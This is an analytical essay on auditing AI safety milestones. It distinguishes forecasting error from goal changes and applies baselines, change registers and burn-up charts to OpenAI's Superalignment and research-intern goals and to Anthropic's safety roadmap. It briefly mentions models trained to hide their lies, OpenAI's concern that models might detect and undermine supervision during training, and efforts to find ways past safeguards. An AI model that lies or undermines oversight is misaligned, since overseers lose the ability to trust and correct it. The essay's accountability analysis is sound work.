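# Telling Changed Goals from Forecasting Errors in AI Alignment Research

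## What a missed milestone can mean

AI safety research programmes sometimes announce a date for a result and then miss it. Suppose a team promises that within two years it will have a tool that can tell when a language model is lying. After three years, it instead releases a program that flags conversations in which the model's internal activity looks unusual, for a person to read. The team explains that the problem turned out to be different from the one it had set out to solve.

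Critics will say the team was too optimistic, and its defenders will answer that the goal changed. Both could be right, because the two claims are about different things. The team was too optimistic if building the lie detector would have taken more than two years with the staff and computers it expected to have. Anyone can check whether the goal changed by comparing the descriptions of the lie detector and the flagging program, without knowing how long either took to build.

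Both claims can be true, or only one. Perhaps the team was on course to finish the lie detector in 23 months, but dropped it after 12 because the flagging program looked more useful, and spent two years on that. Then the forecast was fine. Or perhaps the team worked on the lie detector for two and a half years, got nowhere, and spent the last six months tidying up a by-product. In that case the forecast was badly wrong, but nobody knows by how much, because the team changed goals before learning how long the lie detector would take.

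After a missed milestone, how to adjust the next forecast depends on whether the team underestimated the work or changed its goal. A team that underestimates should extend its dates by as much as its past overruns suggest. *Reasons for Software Effort Estimation Error* (Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2004) puts the average effort overrun in commercial software at 30 to 40 percent, and an article in IEEE Software found that accuracy had barely changed since the 1980s. On those figures, a software team that estimates two years of work should plan for 2.6 to 2.8 years. Extending the date does little for a team that changes goals partway through. That team needs to decide in advance which parts of the goal are fixed and keep a dated record of every change. The software average probably reflects both problems, since changing requirements come up repeatedly in the earlier surveys reviewed in the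 2004 paper.

### Alignment, agendas and commitments

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a modern system instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and the training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only as far as people can judge the answers. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) starts from the premise that humans will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) draws an analogy with chess, where a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's.

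An alignment agenda is a stated programme of research meant to solve part of the alignment problem. Developers commit to much more in some agendas than in others. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which it would then run on vast amounts of computing power to help align still stronger systems. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges and promised the effort 20% of the computing power ("compute") it had secured by July 2023. Anthropic named several research directions, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It said it aimed to find better techniques for making AI systems safer and better ways of identifying how safe they are, but it set no dates. It described its plans as short-term bets, to which it had "little attachment".

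A safety commitment is a company's public promise to take a safety measure, either by a date or when a condition is met. Many conditional promises appear in frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as company protocols for managing the risks of the most advanced models. The policies METR compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's safeguards are insufficient. Other promises have dates. On 3 December 2026, the White House published a voluntary agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic that set deadlines for safety measures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum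 internal standards for those controls are due a month later.

### What a milestone consists of

A milestone is a result that an agenda or commitment says will exist by a date or before an event. To decide whether a team reached it, an auditor needs its scope, which is everything that must be done for it to count, and its acceptance test, which is how to check that it was done. For a lie detector, the scope might be three named models, in English, including versions trained to hide their lies. The test might be to catch 95 of 100 planted lies with at most one false alarm per hundred honest answers. If the team quietly drops the versions trained to hide their lies, the milestone becomes much easier to reach but keeps the same name.

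The December deadlines show that a promise can have a date and still omit most of what is needed to test whether it was kept. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has met its deadline, but, as Stan points out, there is no date by which the auditor must finish. The promise about company boards is even looser. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, so a company that tries to do this and fails has arguably kept its promise.

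The original baseline is the scope, acceptance test, date and assumptions as first published. The current baseline is the same items after all announced changes. In its Cost Guide, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asks government programmes for something similar, a "technical baseline description" that sets out a programme's purpose, system and performance characteristics in one or more documents. It also tells managers to measure performance against an approved plan. In one review, GAO found that an estimate for water and wastewater systems had no such description, and that none of the projects was defined well enough for a reader to understand the scope of work. It is hard to judge whether such an estimate was good, even when the final cost is known.

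Given a baseline, estimating error is the part of a miss that remains when the goal and the resources are held as first stated. For the invented team, this is the gap between two years and however long the lie detector would have taken. The gap between two years and three doesn't measure estimating error, because the three years produced something else. Confusing the two is common outside AI. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, reviewed textbooks and research papers and found that writers frequently use "effort estimate" without making clear what they mean, and that people often evaluate accuracy without ensuring that the estimated and actual effort are comparable.

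Estimating error is different from optimism. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold give the example of two jobs that each took 100 hours but were estimated at 75 and 125. The average size of the error is 25%, but the average lean is zero because the errors point in opposite directions. Optimism is a lean, so it takes a series of forecasts to show it. In the 68 small projects they followed at a Norwegian software company, the average size of the error was 28%, but the average lean was only 8% towards underestimating, so the estimators were only slightly optimistic.

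### Causes of a miss

Optimism and a changed goal are the first explanations people consider for a missed milestone, but there are at least four other possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | What happened | What to do about the next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | The work as first stated takes longer than forecast, and this team's forecasts usually err that way | Lengthen it in line with the team's record |
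| Changed goal | The team works towards a different scope or acceptance test | Fix the scope, date each change, and forecast the new goal separately |
| Resources withdrawn | The goal stands, but the promised people, money or compute never arrive | Find out who controls the resources and what binds them to deliver |
| Changed priorities | The organisation still wants the result but puts other work first | Find out how the work ranks against products |
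| Abandoned work | The team stops before anyone can learn how long the work would have taken | Treat the old forecast as untested |
| Bad luck | The forecast gave only a probability, and the less likely outcome occurred | Leave the method alone until there are many results to count |

Tasks that the goal always required but that nobody listed at the start do not fit the table well. People disagree about whether to count them as optimism or as a changed goal.

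The Superalignment team shows how several of these causes can affect one milestone. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told him that it had never received anything close to the promised compute, and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Five said that access got worse after the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said that the shortage had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

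A missed milestone can also reflect an organization's priorities. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach that, in Kahn's account, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work about future ones.

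The four years end in July 2027. Four years may well have been too optimistic a forecast for the work as OpenAI first described it, but if the problem is still unsolved then, the miss will be poor evidence of that. The forecast assumed a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute, and by these accounts the team OpenAI called its "chief basic research bet" never had that much and lasted ten months. It is also unclear whether the milestone has been withdrawn, since OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute.

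Even the withdrawn resource is hard to measure, because the promise did not define it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether 20% meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% for three years and the bulk in the last. The total under the first reading is four times the total under the others, which differ only in when the resource was due. Under the last reading, a team with very few chips in its first year had not yet lost anything it was owed.

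A missed milestone can be bad luck, which is the cause people mention least. A team that gives itself a 70% chance of finishing on time should be late three times in ten, so a single late result shows almost nothing about its judgement. Ten results show only a little more. If the ten forecasts are independent and the 70% is exactly right, the team will still miss five or more of them about 15% of the time. OpenAI wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed" but gave no probability, so we can't separate bad luck from optimism in its forecast. Jørgensen (2025) points out in *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error* that some error is irreducible, and that an analyst who attributes all of it to lack of skill will prescribe the wrong improvements.

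### Why successes need the same audit

Asking the people involved does not settle why a milestone was missed. In the Norwegian study, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold interviewed eight managers and collected a written report on each of the 68 projects after it ended. People tended to attribute inaccurate estimates to things outside their control and accurate ones to their own skill and experience. Hardly anyone mentioned pressure from clients to lower an estimate, although developers brought it up over lunch. Raters could also read the same sentence in a report as "functionality creep", which is a changed goal, or as an "overlooked task", which is closer to an estimating error. In such cases the researchers recorded both.

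The accurate estimates also needed explaining. One project had unexpected change requests but overran by only 11%, because its manager had put a large buffer into the estimate. Someone who looked only at failures would have missed this case of a changed goal. Another manager had overestimated by 26% but considered the estimate accurate, and credited strict management and competent developers.

In these software projects, the changes mostly added work. Goals can also be made easier, which can hide a forecasting error. If the hypothetical team had limited its lie detector to yes-or-no questions about geography, it could have announced success after two years with no visible error, and it would have made its next forecast the same way. Some safety commitments have also become easier to meet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts assessed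 nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach danger thresholds. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". A list of broken promises would leave out a company that met its weakened pledge.

Changing a goal's wording can make it harder for some companies than for others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces how the scope of the voluntary safety commitments that the White House collected from AI companies in 2023 changed. In July, the commitments covered models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. By September, when eight more companies signed, they covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The two versions are nearly equivalent for the company at the frontier.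 A company far behind it could have released model after model without triggering the July wording, but the September wording applied to its next improvement.

### How little there is to audit

All this requires milestones with dates and tests, and alignment research has few. Anthropic's 2023 goals have neither. OpenAI's goal had a date, but its test, given in a footnote, was to provide evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community" that the problem had been solved. The footnote does not define that community or specify how many of its members must agree.

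Some people doubt that any test could show that the largest milestone, "alignment solved", has been reached. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares alignment to marriage or geopolitics, which people maintain and renegotiate but never finish. It argues that people disagree about whose values a system should follow, and that both the systems and the people keep changing. One reader replied that an automated system competent at this managing and negotiating would itself be the solution. The essay's argument applies to "alignment solved" but not to narrower milestones, such as a lie detector with a stated error rate.

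When a promise includes no test of whether it was kept, an auditor can write one afterwards, but the results have limits. The 2023 White House commitments had no "decidable criteria" for fulfilment, so Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on public documents. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. No company had agreed to this test, and the scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public.

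The scarcity of dated milestones also skews any count of missed ones, because only organisations that set a date can be late. Such a count could include OpenAI's 2023 agenda if it misses its July 2027 deadline, but not Anthropic's agenda from the same year, which names no date.

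## Establishing what was originally promised

An auditor checking a goal with a target date should start from the original announcement. Companies can edit their websites without notice, and a goal announced in a talk may survive only in reporters' paraphrases, so the auditor saves a dated copy of the announcement. The auditor then fills in a short record from that copy before looking at what happened next, because anyone who already knows the result can easily interpret a vague goal as met or missed.

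### The milestone record

| Field | What to write down | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | What will exist, in the original words | Stop, because there is no milestone |
| Acceptance test | Who checks, what they check and the pass mark | Reconstruct a test from the original words and label it as reconstructed |
| Date | The deadline, or the event that sets it | Judge whether the work was done, but never call it late |
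| Stated confidence | A probability, or the exact phrase | Leave it blank, and do not read a firm tone as 100% |
| Assumptions | What the forecast took for granted | Leave it blank, and do not add any that the team first mentions after a miss |
| Promised resources | Amount, unit, timetable and recipient | Judge the result, but do not calculate an estimating error |

The auditor records the sentence that each entry is based on and saves the page that contains it. If only a news report survives, the auditor marks the entry as second-hand, since a paraphrase can change the scope of a promise by dropping a word or two.

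The most awkward omission from an announcement is a test for success. One way to handle it is to write an easy test and a demanding one, both fair readings of the announcement. Suppose a team promised only "a tool that can tell when a language model is lying". The easy test might be to beat chance on one model, and the demanding one to catch 95% of lies from models trained to hide them. If the tool passes both or fails both, the omission doesn't affect the verdict. If it passes only the easy one, the verdict is "cannot be audited".

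A goal that cannot be audited should count as neither a success nor a failure, because that verdict is a finding about the announcement. Suppose an organisation set ten goals, of which it met three, missed two, and left five that cannot be audited. It met three of the five goals that can be checked, but it could have met anywhere from three to eight of the full ten.

### How large contracts protect a baseline

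Managers of large government contracts have long had to stop people from changing the plan to fit the results. Many use earned value management, which gives each piece of work a budget in advance and credits the contractor with that amount when the work is finished, whatever it cost. If a task budgeted at $1 million costs $1.3 million, the contractor gets credit for $1 million, and the overrun is $0.3 million. The budgets, laid out over time, form the performance measurement baseline.

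If a manager raises the task's budget to $1.3 million after spending the money, the overrun disappears. GAO's *EVM Process* uses the term "rubber baseline" for a plan that someone keeps shifting to match spending, and warns that it hides problems until they are difficult or impossible to fix. The industry standard, EIA's *Earned Value Management Systems* (1998), has a section on retroactive changes, or changes to the figures for work already done. The US Department of Defense (DoD) assesses contractors against 32 guidelines drawn from this standard. In DoD's guide to them (2019), three deal with controlling retroactive changes, preventing unauthorized revisions and documenting changes to the baseline.

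The method leaves room for correcting accounting errors and for surprises. Contractors typically hold 5 to 10 percent of a contract's value in reserve. They may spend it on unexpected work within the agreed scope, but GAO says they cannot use it to offset an overrun that has already happened. They should also log every change to the baseline, which a later section adapts to research goals.

These controls are of little use to outsiders if they protect the wrong plan. NASA had committed to having its Space Launch System rocket ready for a first flight by November 2018, but its contractors measured their progress against a more ambitious internal date of December 2017. GAO found that this made it hard to see how the programme was doing against the date NASA had promised. An AI company's internal targets may likewise be harder or easier than its public ones, so an audit of its promises has to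 use the public ones.

### Why Congress asked for two baselines

People can lose track of a weapons programme's first plan even when everyone follows the rules. The Defense Department sets a new baseline when requirements change, when a programme enters a new phase, or when overruns pass certain limits. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) found that each new baseline "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero". The department had told Congress that the unit cost of the F/A-22 fighter had fallen by 0.33% in the four months since its latest baseline. Measured against the first full baseline, set almost 12 years earlier, the unit cost had risen by 72% after inflation. The fighter had been rebaselined 14 times. The unit cost of the Javelin anti-tank missile had risen by 4% from its latest baseline and by 208% from its first.

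These resets weakened the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which Congress had passed in 1982 to expose cost overruns. The law requires the department to notify Congress when a major programme's unit cost grows past set thresholds, which by the early 2000s were 15% and 25% above the current baseline. A programme whose unit cost rose by 14% before each of four resets would never reach the 15% threshold, yet it would end up costing 69% more than first planned.

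Congress closed this gap in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2006. It kept the old thresholds and added two more, at 30% and 50% above the original baseline. The imaginary programme would now cross the first at its third increase and the second at its fourth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, the new standard prevents the department from avoiding a breach "by simply re-baselining", and Congress also hoped it would encourage more realistic initial estimates. The change put eleven programmes in breach that had not been under the old rules. As the law stood in 2016, the department could revise an original baseline only after a critical breach, meaning cost growth of at least 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original.

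The fix was incomplete. In the first cost report under the new rules, the F-22 was more than 50% above its original baseline, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline*, this did not count as a breach because of how Congress had changed the rules.

Congress had a reason to keep the current baseline as well. When a programme can no longer reach its first goals, its managers need a plan they can follow, and GAO accepted that a new baseline serves an important purpose in such cases. GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) took a similar view of government computer projects, where agencies may rebaseline for valid reasons or to mask overruns and delays, and the number alone doesn't show which.

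Even a breach can result from a change in the order rather than a bad estimate. The department planned to buy 24,000 Small Diameter Bombs, then cut the order to 12,600 after reassessing how many it would use. The purchase price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the unit cost defined by law also includes development costs, which were now spread over about half as many bombs. That unit cost rose by 17%, enough for a breach, although the programme's estimators had done nothing obviously wrong.

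### Scoring against both versions

The same remedy works for research goals, though they rarely have a unit cost. The auditor keeps the original baseline fixed and updates the current baseline with each announced change. The auditor then checks whether the outcome met the original goal by its original date, and separately whether it met the revised goal by its revised date.

| Outcome | What it shows about the forecast | What it does not show |
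|---|---|---|
| Passes both | The team delivered what it first promised, when it promised | Whether the estimate was skilful, padded or lucky |
| Fails both | The team missed its goal even after revising it | How much was estimating error, since resources may have gone missing or the change itself may have cost time |
| Passes only the revised goal | The first promise was not kept | Whether the original was too hard or the team dropped it for another reason |
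| Passes only the original goal | The first forecast held, and the shortfall lies in what changed afterwards | Whether anyone made a careful forecast for the new goal |

Most arguments start with the third row, because a team can announce success while its critics point to the first promise. If only the date moved and the team had the resources it expected, the overrun is a fair measure of the estimating error. If the deliverable changed, as it did for the lie-detector team in the previous section, the size of the error is unknown.

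The fourth row is easy to overlook. Suppose the team finishes its English lie detector in two years, as forecast, but had announced halfway through that the tool would also cover Chinese, which it doesn't. The original forecast was accurate for the work it described, though reporters working from the latest announcement would call it a miss. Lengthening the team's next estimate because of that apparent miss would be a mistake.

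People sometimes change a project's goals only so that it will pass. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that the Marine Corps cut its planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and that the programme manager said this was done to avoid a critical breach. Scoring the project against its original plan reveals such a cut only if the planned quantity was recorded, so the record needs to include the full scope as well as the headline number. Similarly, some clinical trials report different outcomes from the ones they registered.

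If either version has no usable test, the auditor writes "cannot be audited" for that version in the table and still scores the other. Two goals that OpenAI set show how much this matters.

### Superalignment: abandoned or pending

OpenAI described its goal in two ways in its July 2023 announcement. At the top, it set out to solve, within four years, how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Further down, the goal was to solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning such systems. The second goal is narrower, since a company could solve the core challenges in experiments and still have years of engineering ahead. A careful record includes both versions, because whether OpenAI is judged to have met its goal in July 2027 could depend on which one is used.

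Most of the other fields can be filled in. The date is July 2027. OpenAI expressed its confidence in phrases, calling the goal "incredibly ambitious" and saying it was "optimistic" about a focused effort. Its assumptions included that researchers could use the models of the day to study many of the problems, and that machine learning experts would find the whole thing tractable. OpenAI warned in a footnote that other assumptions might fail, such as the assumption that models would be unable to detect and undermine supervision during training. It also expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially", which left the method open, so a switch from one line of research to another would not count as a changed goal here. The acceptance test was to convince the field, which leaves a lot of room for dispute, as the previous section explained.

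The resources field is less precise than it looks. OpenAI pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", over four years, but Kahn's source said that nobody told the team how to spread this over time. How much the team was owed by May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded it, depends heavily on the spread. The amounts below are percentages of one year's use of all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, assuming an even pace within each year. Over the ten months to May 2024, the team was due about 17% if the pledge meant 20% a year, about 4% if it meant 5% a year, and only about 1% if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the final year.

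It is also unclear what total the 20% was to come from and who was to receive it. In July 2023 the South China Morning Post reported the pledge as a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Without the words "to date", a reader could take this to include chips that OpenAI had yet to buy, which would make the promise far larger. OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which it expected many teams to work on, so compute used by other teams might count. Kahn reported on what one team received, and the requests that executives refused were for extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets. This reporting is strong evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the pledge has no agreed total.

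As of December 2026, the four-year goal has seven months left, so OpenAI has not yet missed it. There is a fairly strong case that OpenAI has abandoned it. The company dissolved the team and reassigned its members. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out the company's three main goals, and solving superintelligence alignment by 2027 was not among them. The goal could also be called pending, because OpenAI still works on alignment and has not withdrawn the goal in any of the statements cited here. Those statements don't suggest that OpenAI is about to reach it, either. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

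The June plan includes something close to the 2023 deliverable. The Superalignment team was to build an automated alignment researcher, and OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says could also do alignment research. The new date is eight months after the old one, but OpenAI has not presented the new goal as a replacement, and automating research is a different task from making a superintelligent system safe. The auditor should therefore record the new goal separately and leave the first record unchanged.

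If there is no solution by July 2027, the goal will have failed against its original baseline, but for the reasons given earlier, we will learn little from that about the forecast.

### The research intern: declared reached

OpenAI's other goal has the opposite problem, since the company says it met that goal. In October 2025 Altman and Pachocki announced that OpenAI would have an AI "research intern" by September 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the intern as a system designed to significantly accelerate human research. These statements give a date and a rough description of the system, but they don't specify what tasks it must do, how often it must succeed or how much help it may have.

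The details came later. By March 2026, the goal was an "autonomous AI research intern" that could take on tasks that would take a person a few days (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). On 6 September, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". By its definition, an intern works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days.

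The length of the tasks counts in OpenAI's favour because it was in print about six months before the deadline. The human role is harder to judge. "Autonomous" and "under human direction" suggest different degrees of independence, though both can describe someone who receives an assignment and then works alone. The October wording also arguably implied human direction, since people supervise interns. It would be unfair to say that OpenAI plainly weakened its goal in September, because the October wording hardly set a standard.

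OpenAI's own data show why the wording matters. In the six months up to July, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, although Kahn describes the range as the time agents took. These tasks would therefore take a person at most one working day, while the definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days. OpenAI also reported that agents need significant steering, "especially as task complexity rises", so longer tasks probably involved more help.

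The interventions don't count against the goal under the September definition, because a system that works under human direction may receive some. Under the March wording they are a real problem, at least if they were corrections and not just answers to questions. The data may understate or overstate what the models could do. They average over several months, so the September models may have needed less help. But an AI classifier judged the outcomes, OpenAI counted only tasks with a clear result, and researchers presumably handed over the tasks they thought an agent could manage.

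The same post also reports that agents at OpenAI now put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This figure is weak evidence about the goal because, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A high success rate on multi-day tasks would be better evidence. OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen, but none of the earlier wordings of the goal specified how high they had to be.

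The intern meets the September definition on OpenAI's own measurements. The October wording could be read as requiring only useful, bounded research tasks under supervision, which the system very likely can do. It could also be read as requiring the system to complete most multi-day assignments with only an occasional check-in, as a good human intern might, and the published figures are not enough to tell whether it can. The original goal is therefore scored "cannot be audited". This may be harsh on OpenAI, which has probably built something that many researchers would happily call an intern. But it means that the case is weak evidence that OpenAI forecasts well, even though the announced date and the declared success match to the month.

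There is still time to do better with the next deadline, in March 2028. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's first announcement set the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run independent projects. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki believed that by that deadline "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working in tandem with OpenAI's staff. In September, the company described a researcher that works under human supervision. Agents that did 40% of OpenAI's research alongside its employees, but could not run a project alone, would arguably meet the June wording but not the original goal.

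## Recording and classifying changes to a goal

Comparing two wordings of a goal, as with OpenAI's autonomous researcher, is enough to establish that the goal changed, but not when, why or by whom. Builders have long recorded these details because someone has to pay for every change to a building.

### How a change order works

A change order is a dated record of an agreed change to a project's scope, price or schedule, with the reason for it. The process starts with a request, for example when the owner of a half-built school wants a bigger kitchen or the contractor finds a drain where the drawings show solid ground. The contractor works out what the change will cost and how many days it will add. The owner's architect or engineer checks the price and whether the contract already required the work, in which case the contractor gets nothing extra. The owner then accepts, bargains or refuses.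 If the two sides agree, they sign the order and the contractor goes ahead. If the work can't wait for a price, the owner can usually tell the contractor to start and settle the price later.

A typical change order describes the change and adjusts the price and the completion date. It also lists the original price, the net price change from all earlier orders, and the new price, so someone who has only the latest order can still see what the owner first agreed to pay.

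A directed change is one the owner formally orders. In a constructive change, the owner or the owner's staff do something that adds to the work without a formal order. An inspector might reject brickwork that meets the specification and insist on a finer finish. Or the owner might refuse to extend the deadline after a flood, so the crew has to work overtime to meet it. The standard changes clause in US federal construction contracts has long let contractors claim for constructive changes, but they must give written notice of the date, the circumstances and the source of the instruction. They generally cannot recover costs incurred more than 20 days before the notice. This makes it hard for a contractor who finishes late to claim afterwards that the owner had been changing the job throughout.

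A cardinal change is so large that the result is a different contract. An owner who ordered a warehouse cannot use a change order to turn it into a hospital, and a contractor who refuses to build the hospital has not broken the contract. Courts have set no fixed percentage, but look at how far the work differs from what the two sides bargained for. Many small changes can add up to a cardinal one.

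Research projects have equivalents of these changes. If the lie-detector team's director tells the team halfway through to cover Chinese as well as English, that is a directed change. A constructive change is harder to spot because nobody revises the goal. For example, the colleagues who will use the tool might refuse to accept it until it works on each new model, so a tool planned for three models has to work on seven. If the team gives up on detecting lies and instead builds a program that flags unusual activity, that is a cardinal change, and the new program needs its own record.

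In building, an owner and a contractor want opposite things from a change order, so each has a reason to check what the other writes. But a company that makes a safety promise usually sets the goal, changes it and judges the result itself, and nobody loses money if the record is vague. An auditor therefore has to record whether the change made the goal easier and what the team knew at the time, which a builder rarely needs to do.

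### The change register

A change register lists every change made to a goal since its original baseline. Each entry needs seven fields. In the example, the lie-detector team drops the most difficult models from its scope.

| Field | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the change took effect and, if different, when the public could read about it | Month 20 of 24 |
| Old wording | The exact words | Catch 95 of 100 planted lies on three models, including versions trained to hide their lies |
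| New wording | The exact words | Catch 95 of 100 planted lies on three models |
| Reason given | The team's own reason, whether or not the auditor believes it | "To concentrate on the models people use" |
| Who decided | A person or body | The research director |
| Harder or easier | The auditor's judgement | Easier |
| Before or after the miss was foreseeable | The auditor's judgement, with the evidence | After, since in month 18 the tool caught only 60 of the 100 lies |

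The auditor can fill in "harder or easier" from the two wordings alone, by comparing which results would pass each. The goal has become easier if every result that passed the old wording also passes the new one, along with some that used to fail. It has become harder if some results that used to pass now fail and none that used to fail now pass. If some results pass only the old wording and others pass only the new one, the goal is different. If the same results pass both, the team has clarified the goal without changing it.

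The last field is usually the most difficult, because outsiders rarely know when a team first saw that it would be late. Often the auditor can only note how much of the allotted time had passed when the goal changed and write "unclear". The field matters because the same change can be ordinary planning in month 3 and a way to avoid missing the goal in month 22. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi similarly argues that the bar for changing the risk thresholds AI companies set for themselves should be much higher than it is now, especially when the change responds to a pending event. Changes after the deadline are simpler to classify, because they can set a new goal but cannot affect whether the team met the old one.

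### Burn-up charts

A register lists changes one by one. Software teams use a burn-up chart to see their combined effect. The horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is the amount of work, often counted in tasks. One line shows the total scope and another the finished work, and the project is done when the two lines meet. A burn-down chart has a single line for the work that remains.

Suppose two teams each start with 40 tasks and expect to finish four a month for ten months. After ten months, both have 20 tasks left, so their burn-down charts end at the same point. But the first team has finished 40 tasks, as it forecast, while its managers added 20 more. The second team has finished only 20 of its original 40. On a burn-up chart, which plots finished work and scope separately, the first team's finished work matches the forecast and its scope rises from 40 tasks to 60. The second team's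 scope stays at 40 and its finished work reaches only half the forecast, so only the second team needs to lengthen its next estimate.

The chart doesn't show why the scope changed. The scope line steps up in the same way whether a manager added a task or the team discovered one that the goal had always required. It can also step down, so the lines may meet because someone cut the work. Numbering each step to match its register entry deals with both problems. Counting the tasks is a bigger difficulty in research, since nobody can say with much confidence which tasks an unsolved problem will require, and one of the 40 tasks may turn out to be most of the work. The chart suits goals that are already lists, such as a set of models on which a tool must work.

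### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Few AI companies publish enough for anyone to fill in a register. Anthropic is a partial exception. Since February 2026 its safety policy has required it to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the roadmap with reasons, and the log had 12 entries by 19 October. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording of completed, changed or retired goals, usually along with how confident the company was of meeting them.

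Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot see changes to those parts. It gives the full version to its staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes the roadmap's goals as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" rather than hard commitments.

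The roadmap began with eight goals, and the table gives the fate of each by the update of 19 October.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Fate by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April, according to Anthropic; goals for two projects replaced it |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Report finished on 29 March; on 5 May Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
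| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to an entry of 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | New wording on 10 July; retired on 19 October |
| Outdo the bug bounty at finding ways past safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October, according to Anthropic |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open, with no change announced |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Open, with no change announced |
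| Improve security in many areas ("leveling up across the board") | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic added two areas on 19 October |

Soon after the launch, an outside source, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, listed the same target dates for the last six goals in the table. The summaries of the three open goals are also the same in October as in the version that Anthropic (2026) had online in May.

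A burn-up chart gives a better picture of the roadmap than a count of the goals left. Anthropic added two project goals in April and two policy goals in October, raising the total from eight to 12. By its own assessment, it had completed six and retired one by 19 October, which left five open. A burn-down chart would show open goals falling from eight to five, as if Anthropic had finished only three. Even the burn-up count is a poor measure of how much work is done, because the goals differ so much in size. Anthropic gave itself six weeks to choose its security projects and 16 months for "leveling up".

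The log supplies most of the register's first four fields. The fifth, who decided, is usually just "we". The Responsible Scaling Policy names the people who must propose and approve changes to the policy itself, but its roadmap section names nobody. The auditor has to supply the last two fields.

Even the simple entries can be misread. The policy goal was due on 1 July, and the entry declaring it met is dated 8 July. This does not show that the goal was met a week late, because 8 July is when Anthropic judged the goal met, not when it published the framework it counts as the proposals.

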